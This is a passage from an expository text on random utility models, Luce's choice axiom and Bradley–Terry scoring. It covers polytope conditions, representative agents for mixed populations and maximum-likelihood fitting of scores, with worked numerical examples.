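Yellott proved that menus of three options are enough to single out the Gumbel distribution. Suppose the shocks are independent draws from a single distribution, and consider every menu of two or more options from a set of at least three. The model then allows exactly the same choice probabilities as Luce's formula if and only if the shocks are Gumbel.

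The normal distribution is an exception, because choices between pairs alone are enough to identify it. If the difference between two independent shocks is normal, each shock must be normal too. Yellott notes that Thurstone seems to have assumed this in 1927, nine years before Harald Cramér proved the theorem that implies it.

The independence condition is essential. If hunger adds the same random amount to the utility of every snack, the best snack stays the same, and so do the choice probabilities, but the shocks are now correlated and need not be Gumbel. Even with perfect data from every menu, an analyst could not recover the distribution of the shocks.

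Yellott also gave a reason to single out the Gumbel distribution without assuming Luce's formula. If someone choosing among coffee, tea and milk is instead offered k identical cups of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should not change. When each cup has its own independent Gumbel shock, the largest of k shocks is distributed like a single shock shifted up by ln k. All three drinks gain the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change. Yellott proved that no other distribution achieves this for every k.

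### The condition for three options

Without any assumption about the shocks, random utility still restricts pairwise choices. For three options, consider the statements "1 is above 2", "2 is above 3" and "3 is above 1". No ranking can make all three true, because they form a cycle. Nor can all three be false, because that would be a cycle in the other direction. Every ranking therefore makes either one or two of them true. The average number of true statements across the population is p<sub>12</sub> + p<sub>23</sub> + p<sub>31</sub>, so

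1 ≤ p<sub>12</sub> + p<sub>23</sub> + p<sub>31</sub> ≤ 2.

The lower limit is known as the triangle inequality, because it can be written as p<sub>13</sub> ≤ p<sub>12</sub> + p<sub>23</sub>. It holds because anyone who ranks 1 above 3 must rank 1 above 2, or 2 above 3, or both. The upper limit is the same rule applied to the reverse cycle.

For three options, these limits are also sufficient, so some distribution over rankings reproduces any three probabilities that satisfy them. The probabilities p<sub>12</sub>, p<sub>23</sub> and p<sub>13</sub> are the coordinates of a point in a cube. Each ranking is a corner, because it makes every choice certain. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (2026) lists these six corners and notes that pooled shares typically lie in the interior of the solid they span. The other two corners are the cycles. Cutting them off leaves this solid,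 and mixing rankings can produce any point in it. Each cut removes a sixth of the cube's volume, so two thirds of all possible combinations fit random utility.

This restriction is weaker than those of the one-score models. In the earlier example with p<sub>12</sub> = 2/3 and p<sub>23</sub> = 3/4, even the general one-score model requires p<sub>13</sub> to be above 3/4. Random utility allows any value from 5/12 to 1, so option 3 could even be chosen over option 1 in a majority of choices.

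The túngara frogs' choices, which did not fit the one-score model, pass this test easily. The sum for the cycle from B to A to C and back to B is 0.63 + 0.84 + 0.31 = 1.78. Four groups of females with fixed tastes would reproduce the shares exactly: 47% with the ranking B > A > C, 31% with A > C > B, 16% with B > C > A, and 6% with A > B > C. Differences in taste would therefore be enough to produce the shares, though this doesn't show that the females really differed in this way.

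Random utility can fail, however. If p<sub>12</sub> and p<sub>23</sub> are both 0.9, at most 10% of people rank 2 above 1 and at most 10% rank 3 above 2, so at least 80% must rank 1 above 2 and 2 above 3. If only 60% choose 1 over 3, no mixture of fixed rankings can explain the shares.

### More than three options

With more options, the same geometry applies in more dimensions. Each ranking is a corner of a solid called the linear ordering polytope, and the pairwise probabilities that fit random utility are the points in that solid. Its flat faces correspond to the inequalities that an analyst would have to check. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) explains that the triangle inequalities and the requirement that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 are enough for up to five options, but not for six or more.

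Choice shares among six options can satisfy the triangle inequality for every three options even though no distribution over rankings produces them. Call the options A, B, C, a, b and c. Suppose that A always beats b and c, B always beats a and c, C always beats a and b, and every other pair splits evenly. Anyone who ranks a above A must also rank B above a and A above b, and therefore B above b. For the same reason, they must rank C above c. Nobody can therefore rank more than one small letter above its own capital, so the proportions of people who do so for the three letters add up to at most 1. Even splits would require half the population for each letter, or 1.5 in total. These shares violate an inequality called a 3-fence.

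The number of inequalities grows quickly with the number of options. *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (2021) reports 87,472 for seven options. Nobody has a complete list for more than seven, but Davis-Stober and colleagues cite a lower bound of 488,602,996 for eight options, which have only 40,320 rankings.

Probably no short list exists. In the linear ordering problem, every ordered pair of options has a weight, and the task is to find the ranking that maximizes the total weight of the pairs consistent with it. The problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that computer scientists believe have none. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that a fast way to check whether pairwise probabilities fit random utility would also solve the linear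 ordering problem quickly.

An analyst doesn't need the list to check a single set of probabilities, because a computer can search directly for a mixture of rankings that reproduces them. The obstacle is the number of rankings, about 356 trillion for the 17 snacks in Clithero's experiment. Davis-Stober and colleagues avoid listing them all by treating a population as a flow through a network. Everyone starts with the full set of options and repeatedly removes their favourite of those left until none remain. People who have the same options left pass through the same point, even if they removed the others in a different order. The probability p(x,y) is the total flow along the links where people remove x while y is still there. With 17 options, the network has about 1.1 million links.

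### Larger menus

If the data include larger menus, random utility also restricts how shares change when options are added. Write p(x | M) for the probability of choosing x from the menu M. Someone who picks 1 from the menu {1, 2} but not from {1, 2, 3} must have the ranking 3, 1, 2, so the proportion of people with that ranking is

p(1 | {1, 2}) − p(1 | {1, 2, 3}).

In the population of 105, this is 2/3 − 4/7 = 2/21, or 10 people, as the table shows. A proportion can't be negative, so an option's share can't rise when the menu grows.

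With four options there are further conditions. The proportion of people who rank both 3 and 4 above 1, and 1 above 2, is

p(1 | {1, 2}) − p(1 | {1, 2, 3}) − p(1 | {1, 2, 4}) + p(1 | {1, 2, 3, 4}).

Suppose that option 1 has a share of 50% against option 2 alone, 30% when either option 3 or option 4 is added, and 5% when both are added. Its share falls every time the menu grows, but the expression equals −5%. Adding 3 alone lowers option 1's share by 20 points, and so does adding 4 alone. Anyone who stops choosing option 1 when both are added prefers at least one of them to option 1, and would also have switched if only that one had been added. Adding both should therefore lower the share by at most 40 points, but it falls by 45.

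The general expression, called a Block-Marschak polynomial, starts with x's share on a menu M. It then adds x's share on each larger menu containing M if the number of extra options is even, and subtracts it if the number is odd. Each polynomial gives the proportion of people who rank x first in M but below every option outside M. Block and Marschak showed that random utility requires all of these polynomials to be at least zero. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that this condition is also sufficient (*Frame-dependent Random Utility*, 2025), so if none is negative, some distribution over rankings reproduces the choice probabilities on every menu.

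Kono and colleagues describe a short proof by Samuel Fiorini that helps explain why. In it, the polynomials are the flows along the network's links. If an analyst observes choices from every menu, the data determine all the flows, and the analyst only has to check that none is negative. If the data cover only pairs, most of the flows are unknown, and the analyst has to search for a set that fits. More data therefore make the conditions much simpler, but Falmagne's theorem requires choice probabilities for every menu, and 17 snacks form 131,054 menus of two or more.

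Even choice shares from every menu may not determine the proportion of people with each ranking. Suppose that half of a population ranks four options 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other half ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3. In a second population, half rank them 1, 2, 4, 3 and half rank them 2, 1, 3, 4. The two populations have identical choice shares on every menu, but everyone who prefers 1 to 2 also prefers 3 to 4 in the first population and 4 to 3 in the second. With three options, the shares on all the menus do determine the proportions.

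All these conditions also assume that the people facing each menu have the same distribution of tastes. Kono and colleagues give the example of commuters whose transport options depend on where they live. If people who like trains choose to live near stations, the groups facing different menus have different tastes, and comparing choices across menus is no longer valid.

Studies of cereal sales often combine all other breakfasts into one "outside option". Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2026), in *Random Utility with Aggregation*, show that the combined data can violate random utility even when each consumer has a fixed ranking of the actual foods, because the foods inside the outside option may vary from menu to menu. In some of their simulations, the resulting error reversed the estimated order of two options.

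### Random utility and one-score models

Neither class contains the other, but BTL and Thurstone's model belong to both, since each gives every option one score and can be derived from random shocks.

The classic example of choices that fit random utility but not a one-score model is the Condorcet cycle. Three groups of equal size rank the options 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2. Two of the three groups prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. Each of these preferences therefore has probability 2/3, and the three probabilities sum to 2, the upper limit for random utility. Each person's ranking is consistent, but no single ranking fits the pooled choices. A one-score model would need u<sub>1</sub> > u<sub>2</sub> > u<sub>3</sub> > u<sub>1</sub>, which is impossible.

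Si gives an example of the opposite kind, with seven options in a row. Choices between nearby options split almost evenly, while choices between options three or more steps apart are nearly unanimous. To fit the strict one-score model, the shares must also rise with each step. For example, the better option could win 51% of the time at one step, 52% at two, 98% at three, and slightly more beyond that. Evenly spaced scores and a steep curve reproduce these shares exactly. The shares could describe a person who barely notices small differences but almost never misses a large one.

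No population with fixed rankings can do the same. To see why, treat the near-even splits as exactly even and the near-unanimous choices as unanimous, and look at options 3, 4 and 5:

- Half the people rank 3 above 1. Since everyone ranks 1 above both 4 and 5, this half must rank 3 above both as well. Only half the population ranks 3 above 4, and only half ranks 3 above 5, so these must be the same people. Option 3 is therefore never between 4 and 5.
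- The same argument with option 7 in place of 1 shows that 5 is never between 3 and 4.
- The half who rank 4 above 2 must also rank it above 5 and 6, because everyone ranks 2 above those. The half who rank 6 above 4 must also rank 3 above 4, because everyone ranks 3 above 6. The people who rank 4 above 5 are therefore the same people who rank it above 3, and option 4 is never between the other two.

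But in any ranking, one of the three has to be in the middle. With the actual shares, at most 58% of the population can be exceptions to this argument, so at least 42% would still need an impossible ranking.

Si shows that seven is the smallest number of options for which pairwise probabilities can fit a one-score model without fitting any population of people with fixed rankings.

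## When a mixed population can be described as one agent

Whether a mixed population has a representative agent depends on what the agent must have in common with the people. Researchers use the term in at least three ways:

- The agent obeys the same model as the people. If everyone follows BTL, for instance, the pooled choice shares must follow BTL too.
- The agent solves some optimization problem, and the solution is the pooled choice shares. Nobody in the population needs to be solving that problem.
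- The agent's utility is an average of people's utilities. This agent stands for their welfare and may not match their choices at all.

### Averages of people who obey the same model

In *Stochastic Representative Agent*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2016) say that a model has a representative agent if the average behavior of people who each fit the model also fits it. They show that random utility has this property, but Luce's model and several prominent extensions of it do not.

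With two options, BTL can describe a mixed population as one agent, because the average of several probabilities is a probability and BTL can produce any value strictly between 0 and 1. With three options it can fail, because the product rule determines p<sub>13</sub> from the other two probabilities, and averaging does not preserve products.

Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups of BTL choosers. Options 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 9, 1 and 1 in the first group, and 9, 9 and 1 in the second. Both groups favour option 1 over option 3 by nine to one. They differ only on option 2, which the first group rates the same as option 3 and the second rates the same as option 1.

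| | p<sub>12</sub> | p<sub>23</sub> | p<sub>13</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second group | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Pooled | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The pooled odds are 7 to 3 for each of the first two pairs, so BTL predicts odds of 49 to 9 for the last pair, or a probability of 0.845. The actual probability is 0.9. Thurstone's model predicts 0.853, which is hardly better. But the general one-score model fits, and so does a Fechnerian model with evenly spaced scores and a curve that passes through 0.7 at one step and 0.9 at two. An analyst who tried enough curves could attribute the data to a single chooser with an unusual curve, when the data actually come from two groups that disagree about option 2.

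The size of BTL's error depends on how much people differ. If we replace every 9 in this example with 1.5, the pooled probabilities are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.6, and BTL predicts 0.599 for the last.

Disagreement can also make a one-agent description much less accurate. Suppose that 60% of people give options 1, 2 and 3 scores of 81, 9 and 1, and the other 40% give them scores of 9, 1 and 81. Everyone favours option 1 over option 2 by nine to one, but the larger group likes option 3 least and the smaller group likes it most.

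| | p<sub>12</sub> | p<sub>23</sub> | p<sub>13</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.988 |
| 40% of people | 0.900 | 0.012 | 0.100 |
| Pooled | 0.900 | 0.545 | 0.633 |

Since option 1 usually beats 2, and 2 usually beats 3, any one-score model, whatever its curve, requires p<sub>13</sub> to be above 0.9, but it is only 0.633. The pooled choices therefore violate even the least restrictive of the one-score models described earlier, although each person's choices follow BTL, the most restrictive.

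The pooled choices in Clithero's snack experiment have the same pattern. KitKat beat M&M's in 84% of choices, M&M's beat fruit snacks in 58%, and KitKat beat fruit snacks in only 61%. Si gives a population with fixed rankings that would produce these shares exactly:

- 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks.
- 23% rank fruit snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's.
- 16% rank fruit snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat.
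- 3% rank KitKat first, then fruit snacks, then M&M's.

### Why random utility survives averaging

For three options, the BTL probabilities form a curved surface inside the cube of all possible probabilities. The midpoint of two points on this surface usually lies off it. The probabilities that fit random utility form a flat-faced solid that is convex, meaning that the average of any points in it is also in it.

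The same argument works without geometry. If each person has their own distribution over rankings, we can pick a person at random and then draw a ranking from that person's distribution. Overall, this gives a single distribution over rankings, and it produces the pooled choice shares on every menu. For the polarised population above, the race between exponential counters gives the distribution for each group, and a weighted average gives the whole population's (in rounded percentages):

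| Ranking, best to worst | 60% of people | 40% of people | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 80.1 | 0.1 | 48.1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 80.1 | 32.6 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 3.6 |

A random utility agent who draws a new ranking from the last column for every choice would match the pooled shares exactly. But this agent would rank option 3 first on about a third of occasions and last on about half, which describes hardly anyone in either group.

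We also can't infer that individuals are rational from the fact that one agent describes their pooled choices. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) shows that pooled choices can fit random utility even if every individual is irrational. It uses an example from Luce and Raiffa, in which a diner picks chicken over steak but switches to steak if frogs' legs are also on the menu, despite disliking frogs' legs. Suppose that half of all diners do this, that the other half switch from steak to chicken, and that nobody orders frogs' legs when something else is available. Chicken and steak then each get half the orders on both menus. A population in which half always prefer chicken and half always prefer steak would order in the same proportions, even though none of the diners in the example has a consistent ranking.

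### People who differ only in how carefully they choose

People can also value the options the same way and differ only in how noisy their choices are. *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents* (Golman, 2011) studies this case for players in a game, who usually choose actions with higher payoffs but sometimes make errors.

For example, let half of a population have BTL scores of 81, 9 and 1, and let the other half choose completely at random. The pooled probabilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.744. BTL again predicts 0.845 for the last, which is too high here but was too low for the two groups that disagreed about option 2. The errors cancel if about 65% of people come from those two groups and 35% from this population. The pooled probabilities are then 0.7, 0.7 and 0.845, and BTL fits perfectly.

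The general one-score model can describe a mixed population as one agent if everyone has the same scores and only the curves differ. The pooled probabilities then follow the average of the curves, which also rises with the score difference. Golman proves a related result for larger menus. If every individual chooses better-paying options more often than worse-paying ones, so does the representative agent.

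The agent's shocks may have to be correlated across options, even if each person's shocks are independent draws from a single distribution. Golman shows that with two options, independent shocks of some kind can still reproduce the pooled choices. With four or more they cannot, unless the difference between two shocks has the same distribution for everyone. With three it is usually impossible, but Golman could not rule out exceptions. The correlation arises because a careless person has large shocks to every option. If we draw a person at random and one of their shocks is large, the others are probably large too, so the agent's shocks are correlated.

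Golman finds in a companion paper that fitting one noise level to such a population makes people look less rational than they are on average. In the last example, carefulness can be measured by the log-odds that a person chooses an option over one that is one step worse. This is 2.20 for the careful half and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1.10. But the pooled choices between options 1 and 2 imply a carefulness of 0.85, and those between options 1 and 3, which are two steps apart, imply 0.53. Both figures are below the average, and because they differ, an estimate from one pair predicts choices in the other poorly.

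### Mixtures of BTL choosers

Researchers can model the mixture instead of looking for a single BTL agent. In the mixed logit model, each person follows Luce's formula with their own scores, and the population's choice probabilities are the average of each person's probabilities. The log score is usually a weighted sum of an option's features, such as price and quality, with weights that vary from person to person.

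McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that mixed logit can approximate almost any random utility model as closely as one likes. The result holds when utility varies continuously with the options' features and people's characteristics, both of which are bounded, menus have a maximum size, and ties have probability zero.

Such a result should hold for a fixed list of options because a BTL chooser can imitate any fixed ranking as closely as we like. With scores of 10,000, 100 and 1, for example, the chooser picks the better of two neighbouring options 99% of the time, and larger ratios bring this closer to certainty. A mixture of BTL choosers can therefore imitate any distribution over rankings. Three groups of them can produce even the Condorcet cycle almost exactly.

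Every mixture of BTL choosers is consistent with random utility, and every random utility model is close to some mixture of BTL choosers. Pooled choice shares are therefore evidence against the claim that each person obeys BTL only if they are also evidence against random utility in general.

That holds only if people's scores can take any values. McFadden and Train's theorem lets the analyst add as many features, their squares and so on as necessary, but it doesn't specify how many are needed. They cite simulations in which fairly simple mixtures were flexible enough to capture complex differences in taste.

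*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) gives an exact condition for a fixed set of n options offered on different menus. Except in special cases, the model needs at least n − 1 features, counting each squared or combined term as one feature.

In a choice among three sizes of drink, with size as the only feature, the model gives each person a weight on size and each drink a fixed bonus shared by everyone. If the medium drink's bonus is above the average of the other two, its score is always above the average of theirs, so it can't be anybody's last choice. If its bonus is below that average, it can't be anybody's first choice. Apart from the noise, the model therefore can't represent a population in which some people like the medium drink best and others like it least. Adding a second feature, such as the square of the size, removes this restriction.

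Saito's *Axiomatization of the Mixed Logit Model* (2018) calculates how many of these extra terms an exact match requires, except in borderline cases. For 17 snacks with two features each, the scores generally need all powers and products of the features up to the fifth degree.

Many applied studies use far fewer terms. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* examines sales of four DVDs with two recorded features, one fewer than the condition requires. It finds that the usual mixed logit model cannot closely approximate half of the 24 possible rankings. The model also rules out substantial switching between DVDs 1 and 3 under any mixture of tastes, so a shop that relied on it could drop the wrong DVD.

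### An agent who solves an optimization problem

In 1988 Simon Anderson, André de Palma and Jacques-François Thisse published *A Representative Consumer Theory of the Logit Model*. As Feng and colleagues explain, it showed that Luce's formula also describes a single consumer who likes variety. This agent spreads its choice over all the options, giving a share y<sub>i</sub> to option i, and picks the shares that maximize

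Σ y<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub> − Σ y<sub>i</sub> ln y<sub>i</sub>.

The first sum is the expected score. The rest, including the minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, which is zero when one option has the entire share and largest when all the shares are equal.

To find the best shares, move a tiny amount of share from option j to option i. The expected score changes at the rate s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>, and the entropy changes at the rate ln y<sub>j</sub> − ln y<sub>i</sub>. At the maximum, these must cancel:

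ln(y<sub>i</sub>/y<sub>j</sub>) = s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>.

The log-odds between two options equal the difference in their scores, so y<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup>/(e<sup>s<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>s<sub>n</sub></sup>). This is Luce's formula with v<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup>. No option gets a share of zero, because the rate at which entropy rises with an option's share grows without bound as that share approaches zero.

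With BTL scores of 4, 2 and 1, the log scores are 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The agent gets a value of 1.39 from putting everything on option 1 and 1.95 from the best shares, 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which have an expected log score of 0.99 and an entropy of 0.96. In the population of 105 people with fixed rankings described earlier, the same fractions choose each option when all three are available, though none of those people has a taste for variety.

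*On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2002) extended the result from Gumbel shocks to almost any shocks. In its theorem, the agent maximizes Σ y<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub> − V(y), where V is a penalty function that depends on the distribution of the shocks. The shocks must have a joint density that is positive everywhere and doesn't depend on the scores, and the choice probabilities must change smoothly with the scores.

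The proof starts from W(s), the expected utility of the best option. If the score of option i rises by a tiny amount, W rises by that amount multiplied by the probability that i is the best option. The choice probabilities are therefore the slopes of W. A standard construction, the Legendre transform, then defines the cost as

V(y) = max<sub>s</sub> [Σ y<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub> − W(s)].

With this V, the shares that maximize the agent's objective are the slopes of W, so they equal the choice probabilities. For Gumbel shocks, W is ln(e<sup>s<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>s<sub>n</sub></sup>) plus a constant, and V is the negative of the entropy.

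The polarised population meets the theorem's conditions because each person's departure from a common set of scores can count as part of the shock, and the Gumbel noise makes the choice shares vary smoothly with the scores. On the full menu of three options, the population therefore behaves like an optimizing agent, even though no one-score agent fits its pairwise choices. A population with fixed tastes and no noise doesn't meet the conditions, because its shares jump when a change in a score makes a whole group switch options.

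Feng and colleagues show that the converse of the theorem holds for two options but not for more. With three or more options, some optimizing agents match no random utility model. Such an agent can treat options as complements, so that a better score for one option raises the share of another, which random utility never allows.

Hofbauer and Sandholm's example is an agent with the cost V(y) = −Σ ln y<sub>i</sub>, which matches no random utility model if there are four or more options. Suppose this agent gives 30% to option 1 and 70% to option 4, and that options 2 and 3 score so badly that their shares are negligible. Improving option 2 until it takes about 10% lowers option 1's share by 1.61 percentage points, and improving option 3 instead by the same amount has the same effect. Improving both lowers option 1's share by 3.34 points. Under random utility, the joint loss could be at most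 the sum of the separate losses, 3.22 points, for the same reason as when two options are added to a menu.

### An agent with the average utility

An agent that matches people's choices may not reflect how much they care. If 60% of people prefer A to B by one unit of utility and 40% prefer B to A by three units, then A gets 60% of the choices, but average utility is higher under B, so an agent with the average utility would always pick B.

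Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, ask when the average of people's utilities has the same form as the utilities themselves. Let V(x, a) be the utility that a person with taste parameter a, such as a degree of risk aversion, gets from an outcome x. When everyone shares the same outcome, a representative agent needs some parameter ā for which

Σ λ<sub>i</sub>V(x, a<sub>i</sub>) = V(x, ā) for every x,

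where the weights λ<sub>i</sub> add up to 1. Under mild conditions, they prove that such an agent exists for every combination of tastes only if V(x, a) = h(a)f(x) + g(x). In other words, people may differ only in the weight they put on one common function f.

Economists' usual utility functions don't have this form. A common one assumes that each person's relative risk aversion is constant across small and large sums. If two people have relative risk aversions of 0.2 and 0.8, the average of their utility functions has a relative risk aversion of 0.5 at x = 1 but only 0.24 at x = 100, so it is not a function of the same type.

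If people receive separate amounts and the agent evaluates only the average amount, the condition is much stricter, and utility must have the form V(x, a) = c·x + h(a). Moving a dollar from one person to another leaves the average amount unchanged, so it must also leave average utility unchanged. An extra dollar must therefore add the same utility for everyone, however rich they are.

As with choice probabilities, a representative agent is more likely to exist when a broader class of utility functions is allowed. Jackson and Yariv point out that an average of concave functions (those in which each extra unit adds less utility) is also concave. So if the agent's utility for a shared outcome only has to be concave, such an agent always exists, though its utility may be quite unlike that of anyone in the population.

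### Prediction, policy and welfare

Kirman's objections apply even to an agent that matches the pooled choices exactly. One is that the agent may respond to a policy change differently from the population. In the earlier example, half the people pick A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3, so A gets 60% of the choices. If a discount on B triples everyone's odds of choosing B, the two probabilities fall to 0.75 and 0.125, and A's share falls to 44%. For a single BTL agent who chooses A 60% of the time, the same discount would lower A's share to 33%.

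Part of this error comes from fitting the agent to a single set of circumstances. Golman's representative agent has to match the population's average response at every set of payoffs, so it would correctly predict 44%. But it would also fail to predict the effect of a coupon that reached only one of the groups, because the average response to a general discount doesn't reveal how each group responds. Kirman's examples are of this kind. In one, from Kupiec and Sharpe, new limits on borrowing to buy shares affect only some investors, and the agent that represented the market before the rule no longer does afterwards.

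Kirman also doubts that making people more alike would let one agent represent them. Kirman and Koch proved that consumers with identical preferences and almost identical incomes can still have a total demand that no single consumer would produce. That result is about demand for goods as prices change. Similarity helps more with choice probabilities, since BTL choosers with similar scores together choose almost like a single BTL agent, as the example with scores of 1.5 showed.

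Kirman's objection that the agent is an unreliable guide to welfare is harder to answer, and it applies to choice shares too. If A's share is 60%, withdrawing B lowers the entropy agent's welfare by 0.51 units on the log-score scale. But if 40% of people always choose B, the actual loss depends on how strongly they prefer it, which their choices between A and B don't reveal.

A representative consumer does sometimes measure welfare. Dubé, Joo and Kim (2022), in *Discrete-Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory*, consider shoppers who each spend their budget on a single brand and can buy any quantity of it. In the basic model, incomes differ but taste shocks follow the same distribution. A shopper's welfare is then income multiplied by a factor that depends on prices and is the same for everyone. Total demand doesn't depend on how income is divided among shoppers, and the representative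 consumer's utility can serve as a measure of social welfare. The result fails if the goods are indivisible, as cars are. The measure also describes welfare before anyone's shocks are known, so we can't use it to identify which shoppers lose when a brand disappears.

The case for an agent is stronger when the goal is prediction. Golman argues that estimating each person's choice probabilities separately would be tedious, so experimenters pool their data, and pooled data can estimate an agent with the average behaviour. To forecast how new people from the same population will split between A and B, an analyst needs only the pooled probability, whether individuals waver or the population is divided. Forecasts for a pair that nobody has compared, or for a changed product, also depend on the model that links one choice to another. In the polarised population, option 1 gets 90% against option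 2, and option 2 gets 54.5% against option 3. From these figures alone, BTL predicts that option 1 will get 91.5% against option 3, but the true figure is 63.3%.

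## Fitting one score per option to pooled choices

To predict a new comparison, an analyst needs to turn choice shares into scores. If the shares fit BTL exactly, the odds of each option against one reference option give the scores. Pooled shares rarely fit exactly, partly because of chance and partly because no single BTL agent can reproduce the shares of most mixed populations. Analysts therefore look for the scores that fit best, usually by choosing those that make the observed choices most probable (maximum likelihood).

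### Maximum likelihood

Suppose 60 of 100 choices between A and B go to A. If a model gives A probability p each time, the probability of the observed sequence of choices is p<sup>60</sup>(1 − p)<sup>40</sup>. This is largest when p = 0.6, the observed share.

For more options, let w<sub>ij</sub> be the number of times people chose i over j. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, writes the logarithm of the likelihood as

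ℓ(v) = Σ w<sub>ij</sub> [ln v<sub>i</sub> − ln(v<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>j</sub>)],

where the sum covers every ordered pair of options. The formula treats all choices as independent, even if one person made several of them.

Now raise the log score of option i slightly. Each choice of i over j gains log-probability at the rate 1 − p<sub>ij</sub>, and each choice of j over i loses it at the rate p<sub>ij</sub>. If people compared the two options n<sub>ij</sub> times, the net gain from that pair is w<sub>ij</sub> − n<sub>ij</sub>p<sub>ij</sub>. At the maximum, the gains and losses over all of i's rivals cancel:

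Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> n<sub>ij</sub>p<sub>ij</sub>.

The left side is the number of comparisons that option i won, and the right side is the number that the model predicts. The best BTL scores therefore reproduce every option's total wins exactly, but not necessarily its wins against any particular rival. (The normal curve in Thurstone's model doesn't lead to such a simple condition.)

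In the Condorcet cycle described earlier, all three options have the same total number of wins if every pair is compared equally often. The fitted scores are therefore equal, and the model predicts an even split for every pair, although the actual splits are two to one. The model would fit the same scores to a population in which nobody had any preference.

Zermelo's 1929 paper included a method for finding the scores. Rearranging the condition on wins gives

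v<sub>i</sub> = W<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> [n<sub>ij</sub>/(v<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>j</sub>)],

where W<sub>i</sub> is option i's total wins. The analyst starts with any positive scores, puts them into the right side to get new ones, and repeats until they stop changing.

In the polarised population from the previous section, 60% of people like option 3 least and 40% like it most. The choice probabilities are p<sub>12</sub> = 0.900, p<sub>23</sub> = 0.545 and p<sub>13</sub> = 0.633. With 1,000 choices on each pair, option 1 should win about 1,533 comparisons, option 2 about 645 and option 3 about 822. If we start from equal scores and set option 2's log score to zero, the first round gives log scores of 0.87, 0 and 0.24. The second gives 1.12, 0 and 0.27, and later rounds converge to 1.32, 0 and 0.26.

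Hunter explains why the method works. The likelihood is awkward to maximize because the term −ln(v<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>j</sub>) involves two scores at once. Hunter replaces this term with a straight line that touches it at the current scores and lies below it everywhere else. The resulting function is easy to maximize one score at a time, which gives exactly Zermelo's update. This function never exceeds the log-likelihood and equals it at the current scores, so any step that raises the function also raises the likelihood.

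*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to fit the scores, a spectral method called RankCentrality. It uses a random walk among the options. From option i, the walk moves to option j with a probability proportional to how often j beats i, so it spends more time on options that win often. If BTL is true, the long-run share of time on each option is proportional to its score.

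### When finite scores exist

Some data have no best-fitting scores. If an option wins every comparison, raising its score always makes the data more probable, so its estimate grows without limit. This can happen by chance. For example, a chatbot that beats its rivals 70% of the time has a 17% chance of winning all of its first five comparisons.

Hunter gives the exact condition, which Ford published in 1957. For every way of splitting the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other. If nobody has compared an option in one group with an option in the other, the data can't place the groups relative to each other. If all the wins between the groups go one way, doubling every score in the winning group makes the data more probable.

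The second problem can arise even if every option has lost at least once. Suppose that options 1 and 2 have each beaten the other, and options 3 and 4 have each beaten the other, but every choice between the two pairs went to 1 or 2. Then no finite set of scores is best. When the condition holds, there is exactly one set of best scores, apart from the arbitrary scale, and Zermelo's method reaches it from any starting point.

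One person with a fixed ranking cannot satisfy this condition, because their favourite wins every comparison, but a group of such people can. For example, the pooled choices of the 105 people described earlier give BTL scores of 4, 2 and 1, although none of these people has finite scores individually.

When data fail the condition, analysts can still get finite scores by penalizing extreme scores or by using a prior distribution, which describes how likely different scores are before the choices are taken into account. With few comparisons, the scores depend noticeably on the strength of the penalty or on the prior.

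### What the scores estimate when BTL is false

If BTL is false, there are no true BTL scores to find, but the estimates still settle down as the data grow. Let f<sub>ij</sub> be the model's probability of choosing i over j, and let q<sub>ij</sub> be the proportion of all choices that are between these two options. The scores converge to the values that minimize

Σ q<sub>ij</sub> [p<sub>ij</sub> ln(p<sub>ij</sub>/f<sub>ij</sub>) + p<sub>ji</sub> ln(p<sub>ji</sub>/f<sub>ji</sub>)],

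where the sum covers each pair once. The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the actual ones. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Makur and Singh prove that a single closest model exists if the comparisons link all the options, directly or through others, and no choice probability is too close to 0 or 1.

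For the polarised population with equal numbers of choices on each pair, the closest BTL model gives p<sub>12</sub> = 0.790, p<sub>23</sub> = 0.435 and p<sub>13</sub> = 0.743. Each is off by 0.110. The errors are equal in size because the model has to match each option's total wins. If it gives option 1 too few wins over option 2, it must give option 1 the same number of extra wins over option 3, and the same constraint applies to options 2 and 3.

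The closest model also ranks option 3 above option 2, although 54.5% of choices between them go to option 2. It does so because option 3 is chosen in 36.7% of its comparisons with option 1, while option 2 is chosen in only 10% of its comparisons with option 1. BTL requires these indirect comparisons to agree with the direct one. They don't, so the model can't match all three percentages exactly.

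### How the sampling design changes the ranking

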